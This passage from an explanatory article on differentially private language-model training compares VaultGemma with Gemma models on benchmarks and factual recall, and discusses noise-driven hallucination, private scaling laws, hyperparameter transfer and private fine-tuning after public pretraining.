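VaultGemma did worst on TriviaQA, with little more than a quarter of Gemma 3's score. On SIQA, which requires few specific facts, it kept about 80 percent of Gemma 3's lead over guessing. Both results fit the theory. The HellaSwag result doesn't fit as well. That test also requires few specific facts, yet VaultGemma kept only about 40 percent of the lead and scored below GPT-2. Private training seems to have weakened the model's general grasp of language as well as its memory for facts.

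The two Gemma models also differ in ways unrelated to privacy. VaultGemma used the data and most of the design of the Gemma 2 series, while Gemma 3 used a newer recipe, so some of the gap would probably exist even without the noise.

Training VaultGemma also took a lot of computation. The model processed 100,000 batches of about 518,000 sequences each, or 53 trillion tokens in total. That is 53,000 tokens per parameter, whereas a common rule for ordinary training is 20. Under that rule, the same amount of computation could train a model with about 50 billion parameters. Developers often exceed the rule to get a small model that is cheap to run, but rarely by this much.

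### Facts and false claims

A model that fails to learn a fact could leave it out or admit that it doesn't know. Ramesh, Pruthi and colleagues (2026), in *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models*, studied how often private models write something false instead. They fine-tuned GPT-J, a six-billion-parameter model whose training data ended in 2020, on about 20,000 Wikipedia articles, including 231 on science and 124 on AI that were created after 2020. They then gave the model an article's title and had it write the article. FactScore, an automatic method, split the output into single claims and checked them against the real article to measure the share that was correct.

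| Model | AI articles | Science articles |
|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 32.9% | 52.1% |
| Fine-tuned without privacy | 37.7% | 56.1% |
| Fine-tuned with $\varepsilon=16$ | 33.8% | 53.6% |
| Fine-tuned with $\varepsilon=8$ | 31.6% | 53.5% |

Ordinary fine-tuning improved the score by 4.8 points on AI articles and 4.0 on science. Most of this gain disappeared with differential privacy. At $\varepsilon=8$, the model was no better on the AI articles than before fine-tuning. This looks more like a failure to learn new facts than a loss of old ones. In a separate test, Ramesh and colleagues found no significant loss of what GPT-J already knew.

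FactScore's ratings often differed from those of human readers, but five computer science students who checked claims from 30 pairs of AI articles found the same trend. In the better half of the articles, they rated 51 percent of the ordinary model's claims as correct and 43 percent of the private model's. The share of claims supported by the source fell further, from 54 to 32 percent.

Ramesh and colleagues also gave this task to models that Google had trained with and without privacy from the start:

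| Model | AI articles | Science articles | Older Wikipedia articles |
|---|---|---|---|
| VaultGemma ($\varepsilon=2$) | 43.2% | 39.5% | 22.0% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 49.4% | 50.3% | 28.7% |
| Gemma 3 1B | 51.9% | 50.4% | 26.6% |
| GPT-2 XL | 27.7% | 39.1% | 17.6% |

This comparison is better than Google's because it includes Gemma 2 2B, which was trained on the same mixture of data as VaultGemma. Gemma 2 2B has about twice as many parameters, though, so it isn't an exact match either. Gemma 3 1B is the right size but was trained differently. Both models beat VaultGemma by at least 4 points on every set of articles, so neither size nor data alone is likely to explain the gap. On the science articles, VaultGemma did no better than GPT-2 XL, which predates all of the articles.

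The noise seems to make false claims more likely by spreading a model's predictions over more tokens. If an ordinary model gives the right name a probability of 60 percent, a private one might give it 20 percent and divide the rest among many wrong names. The fine-tuned models spread their predictions more widely as the privacy budget tightened. On the new articles, the ranking of candidate tokens also changed, so always choosing the most probable token wouldn't solve the problem.

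Ramesh and colleagues trained GPT-2 on invented facts, such as the capital of a fictional country, to find out how often a fact must appear for the model to learn it. Each fact appeared between 1 and 60 times in every pass over the data, and there were 15 passes. Without differential privacy, the model learned facts that appeared once per pass. At $\varepsilon=30$, it needed 60 appearances per pass. At $\varepsilon=13$ or below, it learned none of the facts, even those that appeared 900 times in total. GPT-2 did even worse when it started with random parameters and so had to learn language at the same time.

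These thresholds probably don't apply to large models. The facts filled only 580 examples per pass, and noise harms training most when there are few examples to average it out. The failure came from the noise that DP-SGD needs to guarantee even a loose privacy bound on so little data. Under the definition of differential privacy itself, a few examples at most would be enough for a model to learn a fact, since at $\varepsilon=13$ one example can multiply a probability by more than 400,000. The experiment can't show whether some other private method could do much better.

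### Larger batches, better settings and more data

McKenna and colleagues looked for the best way to use a fixed amount of computation for private training. They trained versions of BERT, a model that fills in missing words, with 4.5 million to 778 million parameters, at 18 noise levels. They used the results to predict the loss for almost any combination of privacy budget, dataset size and computation.

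The best private models were much smaller than the best ordinary ones. With $10^{22}$ arithmetic operations, the best size was about 100 million parameters with privacy and 10 billion without. Using fewer parameters leaves more computation for large batches, which dilute the noise. The best settings reached a similar loss with 5 to 100 times less computation than settings researchers might otherwise have chosen.

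Past a certain point, more computation barely improves a model trained with differential privacy. A larger batch dilutes the noise, but it also uses each person's text more often, so the developer must add more noise to keep the same $\varepsilon$. With data from 100 million people and $\varepsilon=1$, this point was at about $10^{20}$ operations and a model of 114 million parameters. Further improvement requires data from more people or a larger $\varepsilon$, which means weaker privacy. McKenna and colleagues estimate that training a billion-parameter model well could take data from a billion people, a loose $\varepsilon$ of about 10 and $10^{23}$ operations.

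Google planned VaultGemma with a refined version of these scaling laws, which predicted its final loss to within 1 percent. But the laws predict average loss, so a developer could follow them exactly and still have a model that knows few rare facts.

Private training is sensitive to the learning rate, which sets how far each step moves the parameters, and searching for a good value on a large model takes a lot of computation. *Towards Hyperparameter Transfer for Differentially Private Optimization* (Wang, Bu and Zhang, 2026) gives a method for finding a good value on a small model and converting it for a larger one. For a GPT-2 model with 788 million parameters, this cut the computation for the search by 90 percent. Wang and colleagues tested the method on small tasks, including predicting Shakespeare one character at a time, and did not measure factual recall. They also note that with extremely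 large batches, like VaultGemma's, the noise matters less and their conversion rules reduce to those for clipping alone.

More data helps in a more basic way, because it allows larger batches at the same $\varepsilon$. It should improve the model's grammar, its common knowledge and its knowledge of any fact that the new data repeats. It can't help with a birthday that still appears in only one sequence, because the 2 percent limit at $\varepsilon=2$ is the same whether the dataset has a thousand sequences or 13 billion.

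### Public data first, private data second

A developer can also pretrain a model on public text without noise and use differential privacy only when fine-tuning on sensitive records. The model then learns language and widely known facts before any noise is added, so it has less to learn during fine-tuning. A hospital could adapt a general model to its own notes this way and give its patients a formal privacy guarantee.

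The loss can still be large. The next table shows how Noor and colleagues' models scored on MNLI. This test asks whether one sentence follows from another, and guessing gets about 33 percent right.

| Model | Fine-tuned without privacy | Fine-tuned with $\varepsilon=5$ |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 86.5% | 73.8% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 78.8% | 47.4% |
| Gemma 3 1B | 74.6% | 58.0% |
| VaultGemma | 54.1% | 32.4% |

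These figures probably overstate how much private training hurts performance. To make the comparison fair, the researchers used the same learning rate and the same batches of 64 examples with and without privacy. Private training works best with much larger batches, so a developer who tuned the settings for it would likely lose less performance.

A deeper objection is that public text is also sensitive. The telephone number that Carlini and colleagues extracted from GPT-2, for example, came from a public web page. *VaultGemma* warns that calling a model "private" when only its fine-tuning data is protected can create a false sense of security. The model may already have memorized personal details from the web, and private fine-tuning doesn't erase them. McKenna and colleagues add that developers often collect web text without the explicit consent of the people in it.

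Using differential privacy at both stages would answer this objection. VaultGemma with private fine-tuning is one such model, but it did no better than guessing on MNLI.
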